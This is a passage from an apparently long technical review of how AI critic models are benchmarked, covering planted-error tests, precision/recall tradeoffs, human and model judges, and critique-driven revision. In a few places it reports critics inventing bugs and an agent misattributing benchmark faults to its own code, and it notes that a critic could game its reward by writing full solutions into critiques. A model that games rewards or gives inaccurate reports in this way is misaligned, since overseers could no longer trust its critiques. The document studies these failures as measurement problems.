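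DeltaBench also includes process reward models, which score each section but write no critique. He and colleagues flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. By this rule, a small model from Skywork had an F1 of 3.1%, against 12.0% for a model based on Llama 3.1. But the section that the Skywork model scored lowest in each text was wrong 31.9% of the time, against 12.6% for the Llama model. The Skywork model was better at ranking sections within a text, which the F1 scores did not show because the cut-off was set across the whole dataset.

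When a critic judges one step partly by the steps before it, a single mistake can produce a series of false alarms. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that marks a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong step. In one text, the tool checked a true statement about sums of consecutive integers against a similar but not equivalent claim, judged the statement false, and flagged 18 steps in a row. Across the study, 44.48% of the false alarms had spread from an earlier flag. A tester could fairly count the 18 flags as one invented flaw, which would raise the tool's precision considerably, so the study needs to state whether it counts flags or flaws.

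### Errors planted in research papers

*FLAWS* tests localisation in texts that are much longer than a maths solution. Its 713 test cases are machine-learning papers, each with one planted error that undermines a main claim. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the errors in several stages:

1. The model lists the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds. The error has to be conceptual, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone.
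3. A fresh copy of the model discards edits that announce the error or merely restate a known limitation, and then those it considers too easy.
4. Another fresh copy looks for the error in the altered paper. If it finds the error, the researchers drop it.

Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's passed all four stages. The critic then receives the finished paper and returns up to ten passages, most suspicious first. No passage may be longer than the longest one affected by the error, which prevents the critic from quoting the whole paper. The critic earns credit if any of its passages matches an affected one. Two passages match if fewer than about half of the words need changing to turn one into the other, or if a language model judges that they match.

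| Critic | Error in its first 3 passages | Error in its first 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

All five models are from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what the best critics can do now. Stage 4 also biases the comparison, as OpenAI's one-in-three check does, because it keeps an error only if the model that planted it failed to find it. That counts against GPT-5, which planted 265 of the errors, and even more against Gemini, which planted 448. Gemini still comes last in the researchers' ranking, which uses a separate score meant to reduce such confounding.

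The comparison between critics depends on how many passages each can guess. GPT-5 gained about 6 points for each of its first three guesses and 3 points for each of the next seven, while Gemini gained only 4 points in total from its last seven. One critic could therefore score twice as high as another with ten guesses but not with three. The score also does not penalize wrong guesses. If GPT-5 used all ten and found the error with one guess in each paper where it succeeded, only about 4% of its guesses pointed to the planted error. Nobody judged whether the rest pointed to real problems.

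To check the automatic scoring, three machine-learning researchers labelled a sample of critics' answers by hand, with two people on each paper. The two labellers agreed on 253 of 285 answers. On those answers, 91% of the successes recorded by the automatic scorer were real, and it missed 2% of the real ones, so the scores are slightly too high. A matching passage also doesn't show that the critic understood the error, because FLAWS counts the right paragraph as a success even if the critic picked it for a bad reason.

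### Naming the actual defect

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) presents *Task Verification Bench*, which uses faulty tasks from benchmarks for coding agents. The flaws are natural, and the benchmarks' maintainers have acknowledged them by publishing corrected versions. *Task Verification Bench* gives an agent the original task and checks whether the agent names the defect that the maintainers later fixed.

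Recall was up to 54 percentage points lower under this root-cause rule than when the researchers counted only verdicts. That maximum is well above the 32-point gap in the worked example, but it is not a correction to apply to other scores. The gap may be partly because an agent told to look for defects will often find something to object to. The researchers chose the strict rule because a maintainer can't fix a task when told only that it is faulty. RealCritic's human audit found many poor critiques accompanying correct verdicts, which suggests that the problem is not confined to benchmark tasks.

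GPT-5.4, working as an agent in OpenAI's Codex software, identified the right defect in 35 to 60% of cases, depending on which of three sets of tasks it examined. When it had access to the software that runs the tests, it would try the task, fail, and blame its own code for a fault in the benchmark. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. An agent's score can therefore depend on its tools as well as its skill as a critic.

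### Detection first, then localisation

A single root-cause score doesn't show whether a critic missed a flaw or noticed it but got the reason wrong. In the worked example, the critic detected 80% of the flaws and correctly explained 60% of those (24 of 40), which gives the 48% score. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports detection and explanation separately.

Their models act as shopping or film recommenders, and the flaw is in the user's request. A user might ask for a book with a font larger than 12 points when the catalogue has no information on font size. There are 4,623 such requests, and nothing in the instructions tells the model to look for a problem. Three language models judge each reply. They record whether it detects the faulty premise (yes or no), and then rate from 0 to 2 how well it identifies the cause and how well it handles the problem, for example by asking a question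 or correcting the user. The researchers convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and average them over the detected cases only. The overall score is

detection rate × 2LS ÷ (L + S),

where L is the average for localisation and S the average for handling. GPT-5.5 detected 59.6% of the faulty premises. It had an L of 0.92 and an S of 0.83, so its overall score was 0.52.

The other leading models had similar results. They detected close to 60% of the problems and usually identified the cause of those they detected. Chen and colleagues conclude that detection is the bottleneck. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest detection rate, at 60.0%, but it was slightly worse at the later stages and scored below GPT-5.5 overall. Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, detected 22.7% of the problems and had an L of 0.61.

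L has to be read together with the detection rate because it averages only over detected cases. A critic that notices only the most obvious flaws will usually explain them well and get a high L. Multiplying L by the detection rate gives a fairer comparison, about 0.55 for GPT-5.5 and 0.14 for Llama. Every request in RPCBench is faulty, so a model that objected to every request would reach a detection rate of 100%, and only its poor explanations would reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues also wrote a sound version of each request, which a tester could run to measure false alarms. Two graduate students who rated 500 of the replies agreed with the judges 82.6% of the time.

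### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

A critic can score higher on most of these tests by reporting more flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to mention the planted bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented flaws. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Two critics can therefore differ in recall just because one reports more flaws.

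Suppose the critic in the worked example reported only the problems it was most confident about, and flagged 30 of the 50 flawed answers and 5 of the 50 sound ones. Recall would drop from 80% to 60%, and precision would rise from 67% to 86%. If 100 of 1,000 answers were flawed, the cautious setting would produce 150 flags and the original one 440. With the original setting, somebody would have to check 290 more flags to catch 20 more flawed answers. That may be worthwhile for security bugs, but it wouldn't be for typos.

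Many critics have a setting that controls the balance between precision and recall. The auditing tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) has a language model estimate the probability that each defect it reports is real, and drops any defect below 0.3. It labels those from 0.3 to 0.54 as possible, those up to 0.79 as likely and the rest as confirmed. If the model's estimates are any good, a tester who counts only confirmed reports will generally get higher precision and lower recall than one who counts them all.

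McAleese and colleagues built the setting into the way CriticGPT writes. Its critiques consist of quotations from the code, each followed by a comment, and their procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, searches for the best combination:

1. The software starts the critique with the mark that opens a quotation, so the model has to choose a piece of the code and comment on it. It draws four versions.
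2. A reward model, which the researchers trained to predict contractors' overall ratings of critiques, scores the four versions. The software keeps the best two.
3. It removes the end of each kept version if the model had tried to stop there, adds the opening mark again, and so forces the model to raise another point. It draws four continuations of each, eight in all, and again keeps the best two.
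4. It repeats this until there have been four rounds. The first round gives 4 candidates and the other three give 8 each, which makes 28.
5. From all 28, including the short ones from early rounds, it picks the critique with the highest total of reward score plus a length bonus for each quotation.

Suppose a critique with two comments, each with one quotation, has a reward score of 1.0, and one with four such comments has 0.7 because some of its points are weak. With a bonus of 0.1 per quotation, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the short critique scores higher. With a bonus of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the long one does. By changing the bonus, the researchers can choose how much the critic reports without retraining it. They tried four bonuses, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five quotations per critique, and used the one that averaged four as their standard.

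On the Human Detected Bugs, each bonus gives one point on a curve that plots how often critiques are comprehensive against how often they contain spurious claims. Both rise with the bonus. If two critics lie on the same curve, the one with higher recall is just set to report more. A better critic's curve lies above the other's, meaning it finds more real bugs for the same number of spurious claims.

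ChatGPT became more comprehensive with the same search but did not reach CriticGPT's precision at any bonus, so the search alone doesn't account for CriticGPT's results. Without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive, so it was unclear which was the better critic. ChatGPT had also received more training, so the researchers trained a version of it with a similar amount of data and computing power to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without the search had higher precision and recall than this version.

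The curve does not show which setting to use. McAleese and colleagues wanted to know which setting produces the best model when contractors use the critiques to rate training data, but this would have required a separate round of data collection and training for every point on the curve, which was too expensive. The spurious claims include both harmless nitpicks and invented bugs, and an invented bug can do much more damage if a contractor believes it. The researchers describe the rate of nitpicks and invented bugs as still quite high, even with the search.

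## Scoring critiques against expert judgement

All the scores so far depend on a record of the flaw or a program that can check the answer. Chat replies, research papers and photographs usually come with neither, so testers have people rate the critique, or use a model whose ratings they have compared with people's. The score can be no more accurate than the judges are at telling good critiques from bad ones.

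### Rating critiques one at a time

The simplest method is to ask labellers whether a critique is helpful, as Saunders and colleagues did for critiques of summaries. Their labellers also marked which critiques were clearly and unambiguously helpful, in case the model was earning credit for nitpicks. They tested only summaries in which a person had found a flaw, because there is nothing helpful to say about a flawless one. The best critique model wrote helpful critiques more often than a general-purpose assistant built on the same underlying model, but substantially less often than humans did.

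A numerical scale gives more detail, but raters use scales differently. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), professional arbiters each scored eight model-written critiques of academic articles. The overall average was 3.1, but individual arbiters' averages ran from 1.5 to 4.4. The arbiter with the highest average may have received better critiques or may have been more generous, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

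### Four critiques at once

McAleese and colleagues reduced the effect of such differences by showing each contractor four critiques of the same code together, without naming their authors. The contractor answered the same questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Does it point out the particular bug on record?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
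- Does it contain at least one fake problem (an invented flaw)?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, relative to the other three?

Only the order of the four critiques' scores matters. If a contractor gives one critique a 2 for comprehensiveness and another a 1, the first wins that comparison, just as it would if a more generous contractor had given them a 6 and a 5. A tie counts as half a win for each.

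Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors in 63% of comparisons on code with natural errors, based on overall ratings. On code with planted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The 63% figure is the better guide to everyday code review because CriticGPT was trained mainly on planted bugs.

To put several critics on one scale, the researchers fitted Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. If critics A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a contractor prefers A's critique is

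P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

Solving for the gap between the two scores gives

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P ÷ (1 − P)).

A 63% preference means odds of 0.63 to 0.37, or 1.70. The logarithm of 1.70 is 0.231, so the gap is about 92 points. An 80% preference means odds of 4 to 1, which gives 241 points.

The rate on natural errors was 62.8%, with a 69% confidence interval from 60.5% to 65.1%, or roughly 74 to 108 Elo points. The usual 95% interval would be nearly twice as wide, but still above 50%.

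Elo scores also allow a comparison between critics that nobody compared directly. Contractors preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT 62.7% of the time on the natural errors, a lead of 90 points that almost matches CriticGPT's lead over the contractors. That would make ChatGPT and the contractors about equally good, assuming that quality can be measured on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its thoroughness, no set of scores fits all three preferences. Elo gaps are also only relative, so a gap of 241 points could separate an excellent critic from a good one or a poor critic from a useless one.

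### Who the experts were

The contractors came from the pool that rates ChatGPT's training data. The same pool wrote the human critiques, but nobody rated their own in the evaluation. The contractors typically had about five years of Python experience and took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique. They could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues attributed the weakness of the human critiques mainly to brevity, then to gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing a particular library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

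A contractor who doesn't know a library well enough to find a bug in its use may also be unable to tell whether a critique about that bug is right, which affects their ratings. The 63% result therefore shows that working programmers preferred a model's reviews to those of people like themselves, not that the model reviews code better than a specialist. The researchers think it is surely possible to find people who would beat the models.

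In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged each point in human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised significant points at a higher rate than even the top-rated human reviewer of each paper, but the scientists judged more of the AI reviewers' points to be incorrect or unclear. Of the three AI reviewers, only GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human reviewer on the overall quality of its points. Asking the scientists only which review was better would have hidden this tradeoff between significance and correctness.

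### How often raters agree

Saunders and colleagues' labellers agreed on which critique was better 75% of the time, which is modest given that random choices would agree 50% of the time. If one critique in each pair really is better, and each rater independently picks it with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 75% when q is about 85%. With raters like these, a critic that was better every time would win only about 85% of its comparisons, and one that won 63% would actually be better in about 68%.

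Independent mistakes like these pull every result towards 50%. Shared mistakes do more harm, because raters who all favour long critiques can be wrong even though they agree with one another.

In McAleese and colleagues' study, two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the critiques were of poorly rated ChatGPT code without a bug description. They agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug and came with a description of it. The two sets contained different code, so the description may not explain all of the improvement. Critics trained only on comparisons from unmodified code did much worse, and the researchers suspect that the raters' disagreements had produced a poor reward model.

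### Overlap with a reference critique

Software can also measure how closely a critique resembles an expert's. Studies of automated code review often use BLEU or ROUGE, which score two texts on the words they share. One version of ROUGE, ROUGE-L, uses the length L of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts of m and n words, the score is 2L ÷ (m + n) when precision and recall count equally.

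In the earlier razor problem, the reference is "The second pack is free, so Heather pays for one pack." A false critique might read, "The second pack is not free, so Heather pays for each pack." It has 12 words and shares 10 of them, in the same order, with the 11-word reference, so it scores 0.87. A correct critique might read, "The answer ignores the buy-one-get-one-free offer." It has 10 words, counting the hyphenated words separately, and shares only two in the same order, so it scores 0.19.

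*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) measured how well automatic scores agree with people's ratings of code-review comments, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ROUGE-L reached 0.21 and BLEU-4 reached 0.27, while measures that use a language model did substantially better.

The human reference comments are another weak point. *Code Review is a Conversation* (2026) questions whether a model should reproduce the comment a person wrote, since different comments may be equally valid. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) drops references because human comments are often unclear or irrelevant and miss some issues. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) keeps the references but reports only recall, since a model's comment that matches no reference may still be right.

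### Nine models critique photographs

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues tested what similarity scores mean when there are many good critiques of the same thing. They took 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, and kept the three highest-voted critiques of each. The critics were not vetted experts. Nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5, wrote three critiques of each photograph, with instructions to use 50 to 150 words.

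The researchers compared each model critique with all three human ones, kept the best match, and averaged the results. They also compared each human critique with the other two in the same way, which gave a baseline for human agreement.

| Measure | What it compares | Nine models | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT-cos | the general topic of the two texts | 0.594 to 0.649 | 0.514 |
| BLEURT | meaning, as a model trained on human ratings scores it | −0.932 to −0.601 | −1.077 |
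| ROUGE-L | words shared in the same order | 0.128 to 0.147 | 0.147 |
| BERTScore | meaning, word by word | 0.055 to 0.103 | 0.114 |

All nine models score above the baseline on SBERT-cos and BLEURT, which would suggest that their critiques resemble the human critiques more than the human critiques resemble one another. On ROUGE-L and BERTScore, all nine score at or below the baseline. A developer could therefore claim or deny human-level critique by choosing the measure. Each human critique in the baseline is compared with only two references, while each model critique is compared with three, but the researchers corrected for this and their conclusions held.

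Length had a large effect on scores. When the researchers asked Gemma-4-31B for 20 to 45 words, its BERTScore rose from 0.103 to 0.175 and its ROUGE-L from 0.147 to 0.163, which put it above the baseline on both measures. The photograph mattered surprisingly little. On a sample of 500 posts, GPT-5.5's SBERT-cos score was 0.651 with the photograph and 0.579 with only the post's title and text. Even the lower score was above the 0.514 that human critics reached on the full set.

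One reason may be that models mention almost everything. All nine models discussed composition in more than 97% of their critiques, whereas people did so in 48% of theirs. A critique that covers every aspect will share a topic with almost any reference, but it may not help a photographer decide what to change.

### Four judges, four verdicts

Ghiasvand and colleagues then used models as judges. For 100 photographs per critic, each judge saw the photograph, the post and two critiques in random order, one by a model and one by a person, and chose the one more useful to the photographer. The judges disagreed sharply about InternVL3-8B, a small open model. GPT-4o preferred its critiques to the human ones in 81% of pairs, GPT-5.5 in 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 12% and Claude Opus 5 in 9%. If we ignore ties, InternVL3-8B is about 250 Elo points ahead of the Reddit critics with GPT-4o as the judge and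 about 400 points behind them with Claude Opus 5 as the judge.

All four judges preferred the two strongest critics, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, to the human critics. They also ranked every large model above both of the small ones. A model judge may therefore be good enough to separate strong critics from weak ones, even when its comparisons of models with people are unreliable. Length also affected their judgements. When the researchers asked for critiques of 30 to 60 words, every judge preferred the models 6 to 19 percentage points less often.

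Two people also rated how similar in substance the critiques were in 150 of the pairs. They agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the judges' ratings tracked theirs about as well as the two people's tracked each other. They rated only similarity, so this check can't show which judge was right about usefulness.

### Giving the judge a reference

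Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, gave the judge an annotated critique to mark against. Their benchmark covers four tasks, which are critiquing one answer, comparing two answers, correcting an answer, and scoring another critic's critique. The questions come from nine scenarios: translation, summarisation, question answering, chat, harmlessness, maths worked out in words, maths worked out as a program, and coding with and without the results of running the code. The benchmark has 3,608 items for grading written critiques, which the researchers built and scored in four steps:

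1. Models of different strengths answer about 100 questions in each scenario, and annotators help sort the answers by quality.
2. GPT-4-turbo drafts a reference critique. For maths and coding, it also sees the correct solution.
3. Annotators check the draft and revise it where needed.
4. GPT-4 reads the reference and the critique under test, and scores the critique from 1 to 10. The reference counts as an 8.

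In the comparison task, the critic also has to pick the better answer. It sees the pair in both orders and earns credit only if it chooses correctly both times, so a critic that always prefers the first answer scores zero.

Lan and colleagues checked the judge by correlating its scores with those three people gave to critiques by four models. On a scale where 100 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, GPT-4-turbo reached 66 with the reference and 47 without it. The average for people was 79. The reference raised GPT-3.5-turbo only from 16 to 17, so a reference doesn't make a weak judge reliable. *RAVEL* (2026) found a similar effect when models judged essays and other writing. On one task, removing the reference cut a judge's agreement with people's preferences from 92% to 56%, not far above guessing.

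Lan and colleagues also had two models revise answers using critiques from different sources, and higher-scoring critiques led to better revisions. These checks support using GPT-4 to rank critics that differ widely in quality, but they give weaker support for its scores on open-ended work. Across all the models that tried to score critiques, the average correlation with human scores was 23 in maths and coding but only 3 in the other scenarios, where a tester most needs a judge.

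GPT-4-turbo scored 7.84 for its own critiques of single answers, close to the 8 given to the reference critiques, while Claude-instant-1 scored 5.88. But GPT-4-turbo had drafted the references, the annotators' revision rate for this task was only about 25%, and GPT-4 did the scoring. Lan and colleagues admit that the drafts inevitably influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks. They call the annotators experts, but recruited them from a crowd-working platform and paid them about $5.69 an hour, although they also trained them and inspected a sample of their work. A high score may therefore partly reflect similarity to GPT-4-turbo's style of critique.

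A tester also has to check each new judge for a bias towards length. Lan and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 gave longer critiques higher scores when it had a concise reference. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark for models that work with images, also gives its references a fixed score of 8, but its judge, GPT-4.1, tended to score longer critiques higher.

### Agreement is a weak guarantee of quality

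Studies often call a model judge reliable when it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 points from reviews of seven machine-learning papers. Agreement was 0.624 between the experts and the model and 0.597 among the experts. When experts disagree this much, a judge could pass the test by always giving the most typical rating, because it would differ less from each expert than two experts with strong opinions differ from each other. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) objects that such studies mostly establish face validity, meaning the judge's scores look reasonable. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) adds that models with good average agreement may still differ in how severe they are or which criteria they respond to.

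Agreement with people is also a poor guide when they are wrong. In a trial by Lan and colleagues, annotators writing critiques from scratch sometimes overlooked obvious or severe problems, which is one reason the researchers started from GPT-4's drafts. Saunders and colleagues' unaided labellers missed the hidden flaw in most of the misleading summaries. If a critic finds a flaw that the expert missed, an overlap score gives it no credit, and a human rater may penalise the critic for inventing the flaw unless they check the work again.

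The opposite mistake is to accept a false critique because it sounds right. McAleese and colleagues give CriticGPT's review of a short encryption function as an example. One comment warns that the code imports its library under a name that could clash with that of an older, insecure library. Another warns that the code discards the tag that would show whether somebody had altered the message. Both sound confident, but the researchers report that at least one comment in the review describes an invented bug. A rater who doesn't know the library would have to look it up to find out which comments are wrong.

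In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated model-written answers gave credit for depth and for the number of references, even when the references were of doubtful credibility. The study did not cover critiques, but they can impress raters in the same way.

A tester can estimate how often this happens by mixing in critiques they know are false, such as the coupon critique of the razor answer, and counting how many the raters or model judges accept. Including short and long versions of each makes sense because length swayed the judges of the photograph critiques so much.

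## Scoring whether critiques improve revisions and human review

To judge a critique directly, a tester needs an expert or a record of the flaw. The tester can instead measure whether the critique helps somebody improve the answer, as a good critique should. In subjects with a single right answer, a program can check the revision.

### Marking the correction

Tang and colleagues built their benchmark on this idea. The critic receives a question and an answer, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected answer in the same response. Only the corrected answer earns marks:

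performance = E[ I(y_correction) ], with (y_critic, y_correction) drawn from P(x, s, I_critic).

Here x is the question, s is the old answer, I_critic is the instruction, and P is the range of responses the critic might give. I(y_correction) is 1 if the correction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E averages this over the questions. The critique, y_critic, does not appear in the score. In the razor problem, a response with a final answer of 25 cents scores 1, and one that attributes the error to the coupon and answers 50 cents scores 0.

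The weakness of this score is that a model can take the shortcut described earlier, ignoring the old answer and solving the problem afresh. To try to prevent this, Tang and colleagues instruct the critic to go through the answer step by step, stop at the first error, copy the steps before it and continue from there. They also wrote a check in which a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reads the response and disqualifies the critic if it solves the problem before criticising, or if it names an error and then works around it with its own solution. Human annotators found that 98 of 100 critiques followed the rules, so the researchers left the check out of the standard procedure.

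Both safeguards apply only to the visible text. A reasoning model such as o1-mini works through a problem before it writes its response, so it could solve the problem during that reasoning and then write a critique that fits its solution.

Even a critic that follows its instructions may do a lot of new problem-solving. In one of the benchmark's examples, Dennis and Edward each mow a lawn in 48 minutes and Shawn mows one in 24. The task is to find how many lawns they mow together in two hours. The old answer counts only whole lawns for each person, 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. The critic correctly objects to the rounding, but then switches methods and works out that the three together mow one lawn every 12 minutes, which gives 10. Correcting the old answer would have taken one line, 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 10. The score can't distinguish finding the error from solving the problem another way.

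### Fixes, breakages and baselines

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right. A critic reviews all 100, and a model revises them. The revisions fix 18 wrong answers and break 6 right ones, so 60 + 18 − 6 = 72 are right. Whether the 12-point gain is due to the critiques depends on what the model could have done without them.

| What the model does | Calls to a model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers once | 1 | 60 |
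| Answers, then revises directly | 2 | 70 |
| Answers three times and keeps the most common answer | 3 | 71 |
| Answers, receives a critique, then revises | 3 | 72 |

The score rises from 60 to 72 when the model revises its answers using a critique. Revising without a critique reaches 70, so the critique accounts for only 2 of the 12 points. Making three attempts, which takes the same number of calls as the critique procedure, reaches 71, so the critique adds only 1 point over that baseline. If a different model writes the critique, a tester also needs that model's score when it answers the questions itself. If that score is 75, having the model answer directly works better than using its critiques.

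A gain of 2 points on 100 questions could easily be chance. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) estimates that the difference between two methods tested on the same 100 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 to 3.9 points. A test would need roughly 260 to 1,500 questions for a 2-point gain to equal two standard errors.

The net gain also hides how often a revision does harm. In the example, the revisions fix 45% of the wrong answers (18 of 40) and break 10% of the right ones (6 of 60). If a share a of the original answers is right, the fix rate is f and the breakage rate is b, then the share right after revision is

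a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f.

The gain is zero when a = f ÷ (f + b), which is about 82% here. If the author started with 90 right answers out of 100, the same rates would leave 85 or 86. Real rates would probably change, because a more accurate author's errors are likely to be harder to fix. Still, a critic that helps a weak author can harm a strong one, and readers can't predict which will happen from a study that reports only the net gain. *ReCrit* (2026) reports the two parts separately, as useful corrections minus harmful switches away from a right answer.

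### Six critics on other models' answers

Slightly more than half of the 2,093 answers in RealCritic are wrong, so a critic that approves everything scores about 50%. Tang and colleagues also had each model answer the same questions from scratch as a baseline.

| Model | Answers the question itself | Critiques and corrects another model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
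| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |

All six models beat the 50% baseline, but four of them would have scored higher by ignoring the old answer and solving the problem from scratch. The old answer may have misled them. Only o1-mini gained much from seeing it, and its score without the old answer looks suspiciously low. It answered 20.1% of the college maths questions correctly, compared with 40 to 46% for the other five, possibly because it often failed to present its answers in the required form.

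The averages also hide large differences between subjects. On GSM8K's school problems, the models scored 85 to 94%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six scored below 50%, so approving every answer would have beaten them. On the easy sets, most of the change in score came from correcting wrong answers. On GPQA and the science questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the models lost many points by turning right answers into wrong ones.

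A separate test used only wrong answers, which isolated the ability to correct errors because there were no correct answers to make wrong. Llama-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of the wrong answers to school problems, 18.7% of those to Olympiad problems, and 41.5% across all eight subjects.

Tang and colleagues also ran several rounds of critique. After each one, they asked the critic, "Are you sure your critic is correct?" and told it to analyse the answer again without copying its earlier critique. Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B-Math got steadily worse, Qwen2.5-72B stayed level, and o1-mini kept its gains. The question may have caused some of the decline, since a critic that was right the first time could treat it as a hint that it was wrong.

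### Selecting critiques and counting their cost

Saunders and colleagues compared revision with and without a critique in their summarisation study. They had the model revise every answer, including good ones, and then keep whichever version it rated less likely to contain a flaw. They measured how often the final version beat the original.

For the larger models, both direct revisions and revisions based on critiques clearly improved on the original. For the smaller ones, they had little or no effect, and when the researchers made small models submit their revisions, the critique-based ones were exceptionally bad. Even for large models, revising from a single critique did not appear to beat direct revision. Critique-based revision did better only when the model wrote several critiques and the researchers kept the one it rated most helpful.

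Writing several critiques takes more computing power, so Saunders and colleagues added two baselines. In the first, the model wrote eight new answers from scratch and kept the one it rated least flawed, which takes roughly as much computing power as choosing among critiques. This did about as well as revising with the best critique. In the second, the model revised the same answer eight times without a critique and kept the best version. This seemed to do better still, though the results were noisy. Much of the apparent benefit of critiques may therefore come from the model's ability to choose among its own outputs.

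Mirzaei made the compute comparison stricter by counting every token, or piece of text, that a method generates, including critiques that never reach the final answer. To compare each method with repeated attempts of the same total length, Mirzaei drew 16 attempts at each maths question and calculated how accurate the most common answer would be with 1 to 16 attempts. One method, Self-Refine, has a model critique and rewrite its own answer three times, which takes seven calls to the model.

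With models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, no method reliably beat repeated attempts, and methods in which a model inspected its own work did worse than repeated attempts in all 18 comparisons. Even at 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a similar method were 3.6 to 10.1 points behind. The results cover only small models, maths and self-critique. Taking the most common answer also works only when separate attempts can produce the same answer, which rules it out for essays and most programs.

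In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), by contrast, adding an explicit critique step improved revision in most settings, with the largest gains for the weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its score rose from 55.6% to 58.0% on 500 maths problems, and from 0% to 6.67% on the 2025 AIME competition, a gain of two problems out of 30. The two studies address different questions, since a critique step can improve a revision and still be a worse use of tokens than another attempt.

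### Training a critic by its corrections

A score that a program can compute can also serve as a training signal. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CTRL, which rewards a critic when another model, the generator, uses its critique to write code that passes the tests. Both models start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter programming model, but only the critic is trained.

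Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees how a program did on its tests and writes a critique with that help. The researchers then train the critic to write such critiques without seeing the test results. The second stage uses reinforcement learning:

1. The generator writes a program.
2. The critic writes a group of different critiques of it.
3. The generator revises the program once for each critique.
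4. A revision earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if not.
5. Each critique's reward is its result minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If one revision out of four passes, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The critique that led to the passing revision scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = 1.73 and the other three score −0.58 each, so the critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the successful one. When all four revisions pass or all four fail, every critique scores zero, so a program that is too easy or too hard to fix has no effect on the training.

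On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the results were as follows. Fixes and breakages are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt only | – | – | 7.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder before training | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| The same after the first stage | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4o | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |
| The same after both stages | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
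| Both stages, five rounds of revision | 9.21% | 0.85% | 16.24% |

The fully trained critic fixes about as many programs as GPT-4o but breaks fewer than half as many, so it performs better overall. The first training stage produced more fixes, but breakages cancelled them out. The second stage then cut breakages sharply. A test with only wrong programs would have shown the critic improving after the first stage, even though the pass rate had not changed.

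Xie and colleagues report a 106.1% relative improvement after five rounds, which is a gain of 8.36 percentage points on a low base. Their tables compare the trained critic with a first attempt and with other critics, but not with direct revision. The untrained critic is a reasonable substitute for that baseline because it uses the same procedure and number of calls. Comparing the two critics suggests that training added 3.4 points in a single round.

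The critic also helped GPT-4o, a generator it had not trained with, on CodeContests. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, one critique raised its pass rate from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of more recent problems, GPT-4o reached 33.39% with the trained critic and 35.36% with the untrained one. Programs that Qwen2.5-Coder revised with the trained critic also timed out more often on that benchmark than its first attempts did (16.61% vs. 10.54%).

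The reward depends only on the revised program, so a critic could earn it by writing the whole solution into its critique. Reading a sample of the critiques could show whether this happens, which matters if the critic will be used to explain bugs to people.

### How much depends on the reviser

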